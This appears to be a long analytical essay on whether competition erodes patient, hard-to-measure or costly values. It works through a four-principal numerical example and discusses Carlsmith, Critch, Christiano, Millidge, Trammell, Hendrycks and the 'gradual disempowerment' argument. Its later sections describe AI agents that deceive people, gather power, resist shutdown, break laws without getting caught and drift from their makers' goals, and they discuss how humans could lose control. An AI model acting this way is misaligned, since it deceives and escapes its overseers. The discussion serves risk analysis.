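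Coordination can solve the negative-sum problem, at least in principle, because every party wants the race to end. The two states need a way to make promises that each can trust, and better technology may provide one. Coordination doesn't help against a rival who enjoys the race. In Carlsmith's example, locusts arrive in a galaxy and burn it as fast as possible to reach the next one perhaps 1 per cent sooner. A rival that wanted to turn galaxies into paper clips would agree with others not to do this, since it wants the galaxies. The locusts would refuse because they like burning galaxies, and they would refuse to limit arsenals for the same reason.

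Shulman's post partly answers this question. The Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed as long as this increased the total they could eventually turn into good lives. As the ball-of-stars example shows, they would have a strong reason to do so early on, when a lasting 1 per cent lead is worth more than almost any number of galaxies. They would stop when few unclaimed galaxies remained, and by then the Locusts would gain little by continuing.

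On this account, the Eudaimonians can keep roughly half of what survives, but both sides will have used up a great deal. The Eudaimonians could have agreed with another sensible rival to preserve those resources. Locusts therefore leave them with less even if their share is no smaller, a loss that doesn't show up if we look only at shares.

Carlsmith thinks the usual answer to locust-like rivals is to prevent them from coming into being or to keep them small. That might mean a ban on creating agents with such values, or limits on reproduction, space settlement, new technology and military power. He finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. A power strong enough to enforce such limits could become totalitarian, or stagnate as guilds and monopolies do when they keep everyone else out. It would also have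 to foresee conflicts within its ranks and keep its values from drifting, so such a power may not even be possible.

He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least on locust-like values. This rests on his judgement about which danger is worse, and he says little about how likely locusts are to appear. But he points out that nobody has to create them deliberately. An agent that comes to value power or growth for its own sake may have a small advantage over one that values them as means, so competition may gradually push agents in that direction. If so, there would be no clear point at which to apply a ban.

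A commenter on the talk replied that locusts would probably not burn much of the galaxy. He argued that distances in space are so large that whoever reaches a place first can use a small fraction of its resources to defend it against anyone who doesn't use far more to attack. He thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence in space is easier than attack in most respects, so competition with unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20 per cent on average.

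He also gave reasons for doubt. The most efficient large structures in space may be easy targets because they can't dodge, and defenders who avoided building them would produce less. Somebody might also be able to trigger *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. He put the chance that this is possible at about 40 per cent, based on what better informed people had told him. He didn't count it as an attack, since nobody gains resources by it, but it would allow a very small group to ruin the future for everybody.

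Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently many people say that defence wins in space. Easy defence also makes it more important to arrive first, because latecomers can't take anything back, so whoever gains speed by burning galaxies benefits most when defence is easier. The 20 per cent figure leaves this out because it is based on counting the future as safe in that case. The commenter himself named a race to launch probes as another possible failure, since it would disadvantage people who want time to reflect.

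### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has described how ordinary business could produce something locust-like. In his stories of a "production web", companies first automate their management. The most automated ones negotiate faster and make more deals, so they increasingly trade with one another. Materials, construction, property and utility companies, along with highly flexible manufacturers, eventually supply everything the group needs. Their human boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving them or only appeasing them. In the end the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out.

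Critch wanted to show that the pressure to produce would have much the same result whichever company or government took each step. He claimed that entities with no plan for their resources except to acquire more tend to outcompete entities that want other things, such as good relationships between people and their children.

Christiano accepted that competition makes firms produce and invest a great deal, and that in the extreme case all the machines would predictably invest as efficiently as possible. But this doesn't determine what people do with the proceeds. A company that served its shareholders faithfully would also automate, join the same trading network and invest at nearly the maximum rate. When its shareholders wanted food or clean air, it would pay for them. He asked Critch at what point such a company would stop benefiting its owners, and why.

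Their disagreement is partly about the size of c. Christiano imagined saving 95 per cent of his income in a world where the average is 99. He wrote that his share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to the fraction of income saved, the fall would be closer to a third, which slightly strengthens his point. Taxes usually move far more than that from high savers to low savers. Low-tax countries might gain ground, but he expected that to happen even more slowly, and war typically takes much more from owners than either. He thought competition would most obviously do harm through a race into space or war between groups that save at different rates.

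Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but he worried about an earlier period, when entities that care only about power might quickly get ahead. In his example, two cultures both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture develops that prefers efficient business to those values. The change is too subtle for the two cultures' leaders to meet and ban it. The subculture makes its host more productive, and the host begins to threaten the other culture, which allows a similar subculture to grow in order to keep up.

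When Christiano asked why the subculture should beat people who care about human flourishing but invest for the future, Critch answered that they often find it easiest to gain influence by investing in the power-seekers or copying them. This would create more power-seekers, who could then coordinate because they all want the same thing. Christiano doubted that they would coordinate, arguing that if American and Chinese widget makers both care only about making widgets, a firm that gives its insights to the other country's industry will do worse than one that sells them. Competition should therefore favour firms that charge for their insights, as a firm working for its country's benefit would also do.

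Christiano's objection is strong against any claim that power-seekers win simply because they save more, since the hospital saver can save as much as they do. Critch's mechanism concerns what happens to her money after she invests it. If she owns shares in a power-seeking firm and the law enforces her claim, her wealth grows with the firm and she can build the hospital in 2060. But if the firm becomes able to ignore its shareholders, she has financed a rival. The outcome depends on whether ownership still gives control, which her savings rate and patience don't determine.

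Christiano's argument applies less well to Ben, who saves only half of his profit. In the savings example, a difference of 4 percentage points did little harm because both parties saved nearly everything. In an economy that saved 99 per cent and grew 10,000-fold, Ben would keep only about 1 per cent of his original share. The argument holds for modest consumption and fixed needs, but a principal that consumes a large fraction of its income for ever will still lose nearly all its share.

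### Values that pay for themselves

Beren Millidge, who asked in a talk on competition why selection would now remove values it once produced, gives a more hopeful account of which values survive. In the version of that talk he gave at a San Diego workshop in December 2025, he argues that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats exist because they make cooperation work, and groups that cooperate beat those that don't. In the terms used here, growth is a by-product of these values. People who hold them spend effort on their friends, but they get help in return.

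He also doubts that competition always leads to a single winner. Plankton species compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet none has replaced all the others. One reason is *frequency-dependent selection*. When a species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. In the bakery example, Anna earns 10 per cent however large she becomes. But if competitors copied her recipes, or the town began to regulate her as a monopoly, her g would fall as her share rose. Ben might then keep a stable share despite the festival.

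Millidge names conditions under which cooperative values develop:

- Many agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can stop any one of them.
- They can gain from trade with one another.
- Cheating and deception are possible but the group can detect and punish them.
- Agents meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
- They can't calculate the best action in every case, so they rely on general rules such as not stealing.

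Several of these conditions might not hold for AI. One system may become more powerful than all the others together. If systems can read one another's internal states, cheating may become impossible, and values that exist to deter it would then have no purpose. Systems with a single fixed goal would have less to trade than people, who want many things. Very capable systems might decide case by case whether to keep a promise instead of following a rule. Millidge thinks such a world might still have something recognisable as civilisation, though the AIs wouldn't hold values as moral philosophers understand them.

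However, he expects AI to cooperate better than people in some ways. AI systems could exchange thoughts directly and remember past behaviour for longer. Copies of one mind could do the jobs of the generals and tax collectors who used to betray kings, which would remove one limit on the size of empires. He admits that the result might be a single dominant mind, which would end the balance of power that supports cooperative values.

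Readers of the talk objected that the cooperation might not include human beings. One compared it to that of companies, which have reputations and keep agreements, and said that a world containing only companies would be dead. Another distinguished caring about a friend for his own sake from behaving like a friend for the benefits. Someone who has merely learned that friendly behaviour is useful will stop as soon as it isn't. Millidge mostly agreed. He replied that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but doesn't always, and that the cooperation it produces needn't involve human beings.

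Competition may well preserve honesty towards trading partners, because honesty brings trade. It doesn't protect goals that use up resources without bringing trade, such as caring for people who have nothing to trade. That group includes the very old, and would include all of humanity if AI systems came to do every job better. Carlsmith argues more generally that two things that usually go together tend to separate once somebody optimises hard for only one of them. Even so, he thinks a world of locusts might contain more of value than people assume. The locusts would have to be intelligent and build spaceships, and if any sufficiently sophisticated mind is conscious, they would be conscious too.

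### Whether values and competition will come apart

Some writers on the far future expect values and competition to *decouple*, meaning that competition will stop changing agents' values and the values they start with will determine the outcome. They extend Shulman's argument to say that any agent with enough foresight will see that using up resources now weakens it later, so it will act as the most competitive agent would and pursue its own goals once competition ends. Agents with very different goals would then behave alike while competition lasted.

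The main objection is that saving resources to spend later only helps an agent if whoever spends them still shares its goals. Over long periods, the agent must design successors or change itself a great deal, and check each time that its goals have survived. Agents that are content with any powerful successor can skip the check. Suppose that checking lowers annual growth by half a percentage point. If a lineage that checks and one that doesn't start with equal resources, the one that checks will hold about 49 per cent of their combined resources after ten years and 38 per cent after a hundred.

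If 2 per cent of the careless line's resources pass each year to successors with different goals, only about 14 per cent will still serve the original goals after a century. Anyone who cares about those goals does better to spend resources on the check. Competition favours the careless line but does not favour any particular goal it began with, so the winners may have goals that neither founder would recognise.

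Shulman thinks that machines can keep their goals far more reliably than living things can, because they can compare several copies of the same data and correct errors. Biological mutations are many orders of magnitude more common than the errors that would remain. The argument is convincing for a probe that copies itself exactly, but less so for an agent that has to design a mind more capable than its own, since comparing copies doesn't help when the new design is meant to be different. Human history also suggests that strict control over values has drawbacks. Authoritarian governments restrict what their subjects say to one another partly to keep values from changing, but the most powerful societies today are not the strictest.

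How much a principal loses by checking its successors carefully probably depends on how much it could gain by moving fast. Where new land or new technology is plentiful, those who expand without checking can gain a lot before anyone else arrives. In a settled world with fixed resources they have less to gain, so a principal has time to check its successors carefully. A hospital fund that trains its trustees slowly and admits few new ones would lose little in a century of slow growth, but in a decade when the economy was doubling every year, it might have to choose between hiring people it hadn't checked and falling behind.

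## One worked example with all three properties

To see how patience, measurability and the use of resources interact, suppose that four principals each start with 25 per cent of the resources and compete for sixty years. They all earn 5 per cent a year on what they own. The numbers are illustrative.

- A is a foundation that wants its country to become wiser. It is patient, and nobody can easily measure its progress. It can put off most of its work, so it spends 1 per cent of its resources a year.
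- B is a fund that runs a free clinic, like Emma's. It is patient and can count its patients, but it has to treat them every year, and it spends 4.5 per cent.
- C is a company whose chief executives each want it to be as large as possible when they leave a few years later. They are impatient, anyone can measure the company's size, and they spend nothing that doesn't return.
- D is an arts club whose members want wonderful evenings this season. They are impatient, their success is hard to measure, and they spend 4 per cent.

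Under the growth equation, with no money flowing in or out, A's resources grow at 5 − 1 = 4 per cent a year. With continuous compounding, they multiply by e^(0.04 × 60) = 11.02 over the sixty years. B's multiply by 1.35, C's by 20.09 and D's by 1.82, for a total of 34.28. A's final share is therefore 11.02/34.28, or 32 per cent. The table gives the final shares for this case and the others that follow.

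| | A: foundation | B: clinic | C: company | D: arts club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: each lives on its own returns | 32% | 4% | 59% | 5% |
| Case 2: outside allocators favour measurable goals | 1% | 6% | 92% | under 1% |
| Case 3: a crisis hits A's long-dated projects | 14% | 5% | 75% | 7% |
| Case 3, if A had kept reserves | 26% | 4% | 64% | 6% |

### Case 1: living on returns

The four principals finish in order of spending, from the company, which spends nothing, to the clinic, which spends the most. Patience doesn't explain the order, since the two patient principals, the foundation and the clinic, finish second and last. The clinic loses ground because sick people can't wait for treatment, while the foundation does well because it can postpone its lectures. Sorting the four only by patience would wrongly suggest that competition selects against it, because the patient pair's combined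 share falls from 50 to 36 per cent.

The process is slow. After ten years all four still hold substantial shares, with the company at 31 per cent, the foundation at 28, the club at 21 and the clinic at 20. The foundation's share keeps rising for about 44 years, to 33 per cent, and then begins to fall, because by then the company holds half the total and has raised the average growth rate above 4 per cent. Easley and Yang, who studied especially loss-averse investors, also warn that selection may change wealth shares slowly.

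The company leads the foundation because it grows one percentage point a year faster. If its owners were impatient and took out 1.5 per cent a year to spend, the foundation would finish with 49 per cent and the company with 37. The foundation would also overtake the company if the company's chief executives turned down investments that pay late, as Stein's managers do, and this lowered its return by more than a point.

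In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell asks who would end up owning most of the world if AI and robots did all the work and income came almost entirely from capital. His list includes those who are most patient, "or act that way by saving a lot". The company belongs on the list because of how it behaves, although nobody who runs it cares about the distant future.

Finance theorists have worked out exactly how much of one property makes up for a lack of another. In the markets that Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, analyse, traders bet on uncertain events and differ in patience and in the accuracy of their beliefs. Each trader has a survival index:

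survival index = ln β − [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Here β is the weight the trader gives to next year's spending relative to this year's, p is the true probability of an event, and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The bracket is zero if the trader's belief is correct and grows as the belief gets less accurate. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually has almost nothing to spend.

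Suppose Clara and David, with their discount rates of 1 and 4 per cent, bet every year on the toss of a fair coin. David knows it is fair, but Clara thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance. Her mistake costs her about 2.0 points a year and her discounting 1.0. Together these are less than the 3.9 points David loses by discounting, so she still drives him out. If she thought the chance was 65 per cent, her mistake would cost 4.7 points and he would drive her out. In this market the traders' attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), which concerns investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate, also includes risk aversion in its index. It therefore better fits the case of Emma, who lost ground to Felix because she disliked uneven spending.

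### Case 2: outside allocators who want results

Now suppose that outside allocators add 3 percentage points a year to the growth of principals with measurable goals and subtract 3 from the growth of the others. Investors buy the company's new shares and donors give to the clinic, while members withdraw their money from the club and the legislature taxes foundations that can't show results. The foundation's growth falls from 4 per cent to 1, and the clinic's rises from 0.5 to 3.5. The clinic finishes above the foundation, although it still spends a fraction of its resources 4.5 times as large as the foundation's.

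The foundation's low spending outweighs its poor measurability until the allocators add and take more than 1.75 points, and then the ranking flips. The club falls behind the clinic as soon as the allocators move a quarter of a point. The company finishes first in every version because its goal is measurable and it spends nothing.

These results assume that the allocators have plenty of money of their own. By the end, the company's resources have grown 121-fold, and the allocators still give it 3 per cent of that amount every year. If they could hand out only what they took from the foundation and the club, and divided it between the company and the clinic in proportion to their size, the company would finish with 89 per cent of the total, the clinic with 6, the foundation with 5 and the club with 1. The clinic would still finish narrowly ahead of the foundation.

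The economist Milton Friedman, whom Blume and Easley quote, argued in 1953 that a business that fails to maximise its returns "can be kept in existence only by the addition of resources from the outside". He meant this as a reason to expect such businesses to disappear, but it also explains how the clinic survives where outside resources are plentiful.

This example also assumes that all the allocators judge alike. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), which models generations of AI systems whose test results determine their deployment and funding, makes the same assumption and lists it as a simplification. If half the allocators could judge the foundation's lectures directly and supported it, the foundation's gains and losses would cancel, and it would finish with 8 per cent, ahead of the clinic's 6.

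But somebody would have to put in the effort to make that judgement. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI systems that depend on people to restore them after failures. People can favour systems that have helped human beings, but finding out which ones did so takes effort. If everybody shares equally in the benefits, people who skip the effort do better than those who make it, and careful judgement dies out. Even when careful judges get some private benefit, they last only if enough other people are already judging carefully. A donor who spends a year finding out whether the foundation's lectures work is in a similar position, since she does all the work and the country gets most of the benefit.

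### Case 3: a crisis in year 30

In this case outsiders again give and take nothing, but the foundation has put all its resources into projects that pay off late and that it can't sell early. In year 30 a crisis destroys two thirds of them. The foundation ends with a third of what it would have had, which lowers its share from 32 to 14 per cent. The result would be the same if the crisis came in year 5 or year 55, because the final sum would still fall by two thirds.

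If the foundation had kept reserves that lowered its return by half a point a year but protected it from any loss, it would have finished with a 26 per cent share. Over sixty years, the lower return would reduce its final sum by about 26 per cent, so reserves are worth having if the crisis would destroy more than that. Even without reserves, the foundation keeps second place unless it loses more than about 83 per cent, at which point the club overtakes it.

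The crisis penalises illiquidity, whoever holds the projects. If the company had held them and lost two thirds of its resources, while the foundation lost nothing, the foundation would have finished with 53 per cent and the company with 32. The impatience of the company's chief executives would not have protected it.

Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour a precaution of this kind even when it slows growth. In their model, AI systems of the same lineage share software and computers, so one fault can affect many at once. Time spent helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal years, but people are more likely to restore systems that have helped them after a fault. A lineage that mixes helpful and self-serving behaviour can therefore grow faster in the long run than one that is only helpful or only self-serving.

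The foundation faces a similar choice if it doesn't know when a crisis will come. Suppose it can hold any fraction of its resources in reserve, and that holding everything lowers its growth by half a point a year, while holding less lowers it in proportion. To grow as fast as possible in the long run, it should hold everything in reserve if crises come more often than once in 133 years, and nothing if they come less often than once in 400. If they come once in 200 years, it should hold half.

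Preparing for bad years can also conflict with what owners want. Blume and Easley describe a result by Dutta and Radner that firms which maximise the expected discounted value of their dividends are almost certain to fail eventually, whereas firms that follow some other rules have a chance of lasting for ever. The survivors attract investment, so after a long time, if new firms are varied enough, almost none of the firms still in business will have been maximising profits. Investors can check whether a firm has survived, and here that record brings outside money to firms that have put their own survival ahead of their shareholders' returns.

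### Which competition penalises which property

The clinic finishes behind the foundation in one case and ahead of it in another, although the four principals are the same in every case. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in an experiment with language models. The experimenters gave twenty copies of one AI model arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. The experimenters replaced copies that went bankrupt with new ones, whose instructions were altered versions of the most profitable survivors' instructions.

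In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, mistakes were free but each token (a short piece of text) that a copy wrote cost one unit. The copies came to write about half as much, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Copies that wrote less also calculated less carefully, so selection against long answers removed correct ones too. In a comparison group from which the experimenters removed copies at random, accuracy rose to 67 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant.

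The experimenters chose arithmetic because they already knew that a model is more accurate when its working is longer, and they tested only one model. Their result therefore shows how selection on one trait can change another, but it is not an estimate of how often this happens in real markets. Patience changed in the same way in Case 1, where the patient principals' share fell because one of them was also the heaviest spender.

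| Kind of competition | What it penalises | Who loses in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from a principal's own returns | Spending that can't wait, most of all if it rises with wealth | The clinic, which falls from 25 to 4 per cent |
| Support from outside allocators | Goals whose progress outsiders can't check | The foundation, which gets 1 per cent instead of 32 |
| Earning a higher return | Work that is hard to score, if the principal sells it for a living | The publisher whose AI tools help less than the shop chain's |
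| Surviving a crisis | Assets that the owner can't sell in time, and debts that fall due early | The foundation without reserves |

Impatience isn't in the middle column, but it often leads people to spend, and then the first row applies to them. In the Q&A in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith doubted that there is any single scale of competitiveness. He said that a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. In a mixed contest, the result depends on how much each kind of competition counts. In this example, to make up for 3.5 points of extra spending, the clinic needs to gain 1.75 points of outside support while the foundation loses the same amount.

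### What the example leaves out

In the example, the four principals never fight or try to persuade each other. But in Case 1 the company ends up owning more than the other three combined, and it could spend some of that on lawyers, politicians or soldiers. Carlsmith adds that some values may be easier to persuade people of than others, which would help some principals recruit supporters regardless of what they own.

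They also don't copy each other. If the foundation spent nothing until year 60, it would match the company, and each would have 46 per cent. In Case 2, it could ask the allocators to judge it by its fund manager's returns, which anyone can check. If they agreed and treated it like the company, it would finish with 34 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

As with Clara and David, a flat tax on wealth wouldn't change the shares. A tax that took just over one percentage point a year more from the company than from the foundation would put the foundation first in Case 1. Trammell recommends taxing capital highly and progressively, but he expects owners to move it abroad. If an owner has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of the owner's capital as the other after about a decade at a 5 per cent return,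 or after a year at 100 per cent.

Other rules would hurt the foundation, such as the American requirement that foundations generally spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. If the foundation did so in Case 1, it wouldn't grow at all and would finish last, with a 4 per cent share. Trammell thinks that foundations can largely avoid the rule, and that it will matter little when capital earns many times 5 per cent. In the example, though, a five-point gap in spending reduces the foundation's share by the same amount over sixty years at any return. High returns make the rule less important only in that the economy grows much more before the gap takes effect.

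The example also has no wages. Trammell argues that in the past, saving by the rich tended to correct itself. As capital piled up, each extra machine earned less and wages rose, which helped people who owned nothing. He expects this to stop once machines no longer need workers, so the example resembles that future economy more than the present one. Large fortunes may also earn higher returns than small ones, as the biggest American university endowments did between 1980 and 2010, and this would extend the company's lead.

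Finally, all four keep the same goals for sixty years. If the company passed in year 30 to owners who spent 4 per cent a year, as the club does, the foundation would finish first in Case 1 with 54 per cent, and the company would have 30 per cent. Trammell thinks such spending sprees have been an important limit on family fortunes, and expects the rich to make more use of trusts that stop their heirs from spending.

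Goals can also drift towards growth. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes a simulation of AI farmers, each of which follows a short list of written principles. Repeated revisions to improve performance can weaken the principles that protect people, or merge them with growth goals. The paper compares this to companies whose charters include the public good, while competition makes profit the test in practice. If the foundation's trustees decided in year 30 that size was what mattered and stopped paying for lectures, its final share in Case 1 would rise from 32 to 39 per cent, but it would no longer be using the money to make the country wiser.

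## What obedient AI changes, and where AI-risk arguments mix the three

### Values that outlive their holder

The foundation's trustees could drop its goal in year 30 because a foundation acts through people who didn't found it. In 2013 Christiano argued that this limits what competition can select for. People pass on their values only through "very lossy copies", since nobody can determine what a child or a new employee will care about. Selection can build up only traits that pass reliably from one holder to the next. He thought ending this loss might be the most fundamental change from machine intelligence. Designers could choose a successor's values directly, so the people who cared most about the future would have the most influence over the next generation.

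More faithful copying would make a large difference in Clara and David's case. Suppose the ratio of patient to impatient wealth again rises by a factor of about 2.5 in each generation, and then a tenth of each group's wealth passes to heirs of the other type. In the long run, patient heirs begin each generation with about 84 per cent of the total. If only a hundredth of each group's wealth passes to the other type, they begin with 98 per cent.

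Obedient AI doesn't bring this about by itself. A system that manages Clara's fortune serves her while she lives and then serves her heir, even if he wants to spend the money on a yacht. The loss ends only if the law keeps Clara's written wishes in force after her death, as it does within limits for charitable trusts, but then her mistakes stay in force too. Franklin's trustees turned to medical students, whereas an obedient AI might have gone on looking for apprentices.

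By 2019 Christiano called drift in values between generations the most obvious way people have failed to keep their influence, but he worried about it perhaps a tenth as much as about other changes in values. Earlier generations gave way to his own, and he was inclined to do the same for the next. He also saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within sixty years, after which a generation could refuse to give way, whatever its values.

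Patience doesn't make those values good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people will come to agree on what makes a future good, points out that someone who doesn't discount the future may still be selfish or, like Crawford's fanatics, follow a misguided ideology.

### Trying without being able to tell

Obedience removes one disadvantage of hard-to-measure goals. An obedient AI needs no bonus, so its principal avoids the risky pay that made poor measures of performance expensive to use in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. If the foundation asks its system for lectures that make listeners wiser, the system won't drift towards lectures that merely fill the hall.

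But the system may be unable to identify which lectures make people wiser, because it gets almost no evidence about how a lecture affects someone's judgement ten years later. It can honestly report its uncertainty, which is useful, but the shop chain's AI still improves faster. So the advantage of measurable goals that Christiano described in Part I of *What failure looks like* shrinks but doesn't disappear.

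Obedient AI also does little to help donors, because it obeys the foundation. A donor has as much reason to doubt its reports as those of a human press officer. If the trustees want money more than they want honesty, an obedient AI will write the most persuasive report it can. Outside support, f, will therefore still favour results that donors can check for themselves.

Cheap labour helps more than obedience does in some cases. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, explains that so much software is insecure because developers have a direct incentive to add features, while a security bug does them no harm until somebody exploits it. Even then, the harm often falls on other people. An exception is Donald Knuth's typesetting program TeX, which has received only bug fixes since he stopped adding features in 1990. Barak expects that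 if the cost of writing code falls to nearly zero, developers will no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs. Cheap labour would help here because programmers already know how to find and fix bugs. The foundation, however, could make twice as many lectures and still not know which of them worked.

Carlsmith uses the term *alignment tax* for the extra resources needed to point an AI at a good goal, which may be large because clicks are easier to measure than goodness. He distinguishes this from disadvantages that come from the content of the goal. A firm that refuses to lie loses some sales even if its AI carries out that policy perfectly. Better engineering can make it easier to point the AI at the goal, but the firm would still lose those sales.

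### Labour, values and the things people value

Carlsmith thinks that human workers will eventually be far less efficient than machines at almost everything. He is not reassured that people will always want human priests and poets, because this assumes that people will still have the money to pay them. But he argues that human values may remain competitive even if human labour doesn't. To explain how, he separates labour, the values that direct it, and the thing valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are the thing valued. Today one person often fills all three roles, since most workers work for their own welfare. In a more automated world, AI systems could earn money and fight wars on a person's behalf, then give her the resources to use as she likes. Carlsmith finds this picture odd in many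 ways, but thinks its central idea is sound.

In the notation used so far, such a person lives entirely on r and f, so she needs to own something or have somebody's support. Suppose an accountant earns €40,000 a year and owns €50,000 in shares that return 5 per cent, while her neighbour has no job but owns €1 million in the same shares. AI systems then take over accounting and raise the return on shares to 20 per cent. Her income falls from €42,500 to €10,000, and his rises from €50,000 to €200,000. The return would have to reach 85 per cent to restore her old income. The two may have the same discount rate and want the same things. She is poorer because she lost the resource she was living on, not because competition penalised any of her goals.

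*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. If machines do the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and what most people want has less effect on what the economy produces.

Trammell's essay on who would own capital after full automation relies on saving and on the higher returns that large fortunes earn. Patience matters only because it leads people to save, and measurability plays no part. Forethought similarly argues that altruists have a reason to save more than others, so that they can help more people later.

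Forethought also examines the argument that, because people's selfish wants are easier to satisfy than their altruistic ones, very rich people might spend almost everything beyond a certain point on others. The fraction of wealth that an owner spends on herself would then fall as AI made her richer. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as wanting to own as many galaxies as possible, or more of them than a rival. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a real return of 5 per cent would yield $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. This is weak evidence about people a million times richer, but it gives little reason to expect that an economy owned by a few people would look after the accountant out of generosity.

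### Can an AI that respects its user plan far enough ahead?

Even a human who owns plenty might lose ground if her AI served her too literally. This was one of Wei Dai's main objections to the strategy-stealing assumption. His argument runs as follows:

1. People make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist who pursues what they would want after careful thought.
2. An AI that respects its user's short-term preferences, and lets her correct it, will also respect her mistakes.
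3. An AI with a long-term goal of its own plans with all the ability it has, and can take advantage of those mistakes.
4. Some of its strategies are too subtle for her to understand, so she can't have them copied.

Christiano replied that the short-term preference he had in mind was something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", not "start a car company". The AI wouldn't have to work out its user's deepest values in advance. It could get into a good position to influence the world and later ask her how to use that influence. Even if it understood nothing about her, it should do no worse than an AI looking for a strategy that is useful for many different long-term goals.

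This answers Dai on patience. A person's present wish can direct forty years of investment, and the AI needs no distant goal of its own to carry it out. But Dai then asked what would happen if the user failed to see that some resource was valuable, such as a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes a long time to develop. Christiano answered that if the user expects other agents' resources to prove more useful than hers, her AI would do better, by her own standards, to gather what they gather.

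Dai wasn't satisfied, and compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. She can see that her opponent is getting better positions, but all she can do is let an AI that plays to win choose every move, whatever she thinks of its choices. Christiano's proposal was close to this. His imagined AI would learn from an even smarter one, whose judgements about resources would take into account everything that rival AIs knew. Dai concluded that the user would have to accept plans that she could evaluate with the help of other AI systems but could not understand on her own.

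Their remaining disagreement is mostly about measurability. Influence is harder to measure than money, and a user who approves only what she can check will turn down good opportunities. If that lowers her annual return by 2 percentage points, and she starts level with a rival who accepts everything, she will have 40 per cent of their joint resources after twenty years. She can avoid this by trusting her AI's evaluations, which is reasonable if the AI is obedient and dangerous if it isn't. She may also waste influence that the AI has gathered for her. Dai mentioned in the same discussion that people's values may not be consistent over time. An AI that asks her later will get her later answer, even if it conflicts with her earlier plans, as it did for the man who wanted one more year every year.

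### Natural selection among AI systems

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AI systems over human beings. His argument combines several advantages, and only some of them involve the three properties:

1. Firms and governments adapt AI agents to different tasks and set them different limits, so the agents vary. This step needs none of the three properties.
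2. Rivalry leads firms and governments to delegate more, and they stop checking the agents' work after months or years without a need for correction. This relies partly on measurability, because slow or hidden damage leaves a clean record.
3. Agents under weaker limits do better. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. The advantage is a higher r, and it comes from the principal's lack of scruples.
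4. Agents that deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown spread further than others. They have resource-building goals, or act as if they had.
5. AI systems design their successors, with new generations perhaps only minutes apart, and the least constrained systems drift furthest from their makers' intentions. This relies on lossy copying.

None of these steps requires a short time horizon. A firm planning for the next century gains as much from delegation and weak limits as one planning for the next quarter.

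An obedient AI won't deceive its principal or drift from the principal's wishes, but it may still work under weak limits. An agent that breaks the law because its owner told it not to get caught is doing what its owner wants. In principle, regulators can remove the advantage of breaking the law. If a breach earns €1 million and they detect one in ten, a fine above €10 million makes it unprofitable on average. Whether this works in practice depends on how well they can measure breaches.

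Hendrycks defined "selfish" behaviour broadly, as behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He often counts an AI as selfish when it takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless. An AI that replaced an accountant would therefore be selfish even if it were perfectly obedient and honest. A system can also spread without gaining resources. An obedient system could end up running the accounts of every firm in the world without owning anything, since the profits would go to its makers and users.

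Each of these steps could hold without the others. If weak limits give an advantage but the other steps fail, unscrupulous principals gain on careful ones, and humans still direct the resources. If checking declines on its own, hidden harm may build up everywhere without changing anyone's share of resources. If power-seeking agents spread but copying is faithful, the agents' original goals matter for a very long time. Christiano expected machines to copy values more faithfully than people do, whereas Hendrycks expected machines to change faster. Both could be right, because an owner can copy a system exactly but will often want to change it when rivals improve theirs.

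Later work casts doubt on the claim that competition makes AI selfish. In Lo and Zhao's model, lineages that sometimes help people can outgrow purely self-serving ones, and Millidge expects competition among agents of similar power to favour cooperation. Hendrycks had expected the mechanisms that produce cooperation among humans to fail for AI, and several of the conditions Millidge sets for cooperation might indeed not hold. Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiments also suggest that the traits that win depend on what a market charges for.

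### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues need no selfish agents for their argument. They claim that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even while each AI system meets the goals that somebody set for it. Here are their six claims and what each relies on:

| Claim | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| The economy, culture and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to | None of the three properties |
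| They serve people because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought | People's income and bargaining power |
| If the systems need people less, they may drift away from what people want | The loss of that income and power |
| Where the systems already reward bad outcomes, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively | Mostly measurability, since a reward often follows a proxy |
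| Trouble in one system spreads to the others | The use of resources to buy influence |
| People eventually can't command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps can't stay alive | A human resource share close to zero |

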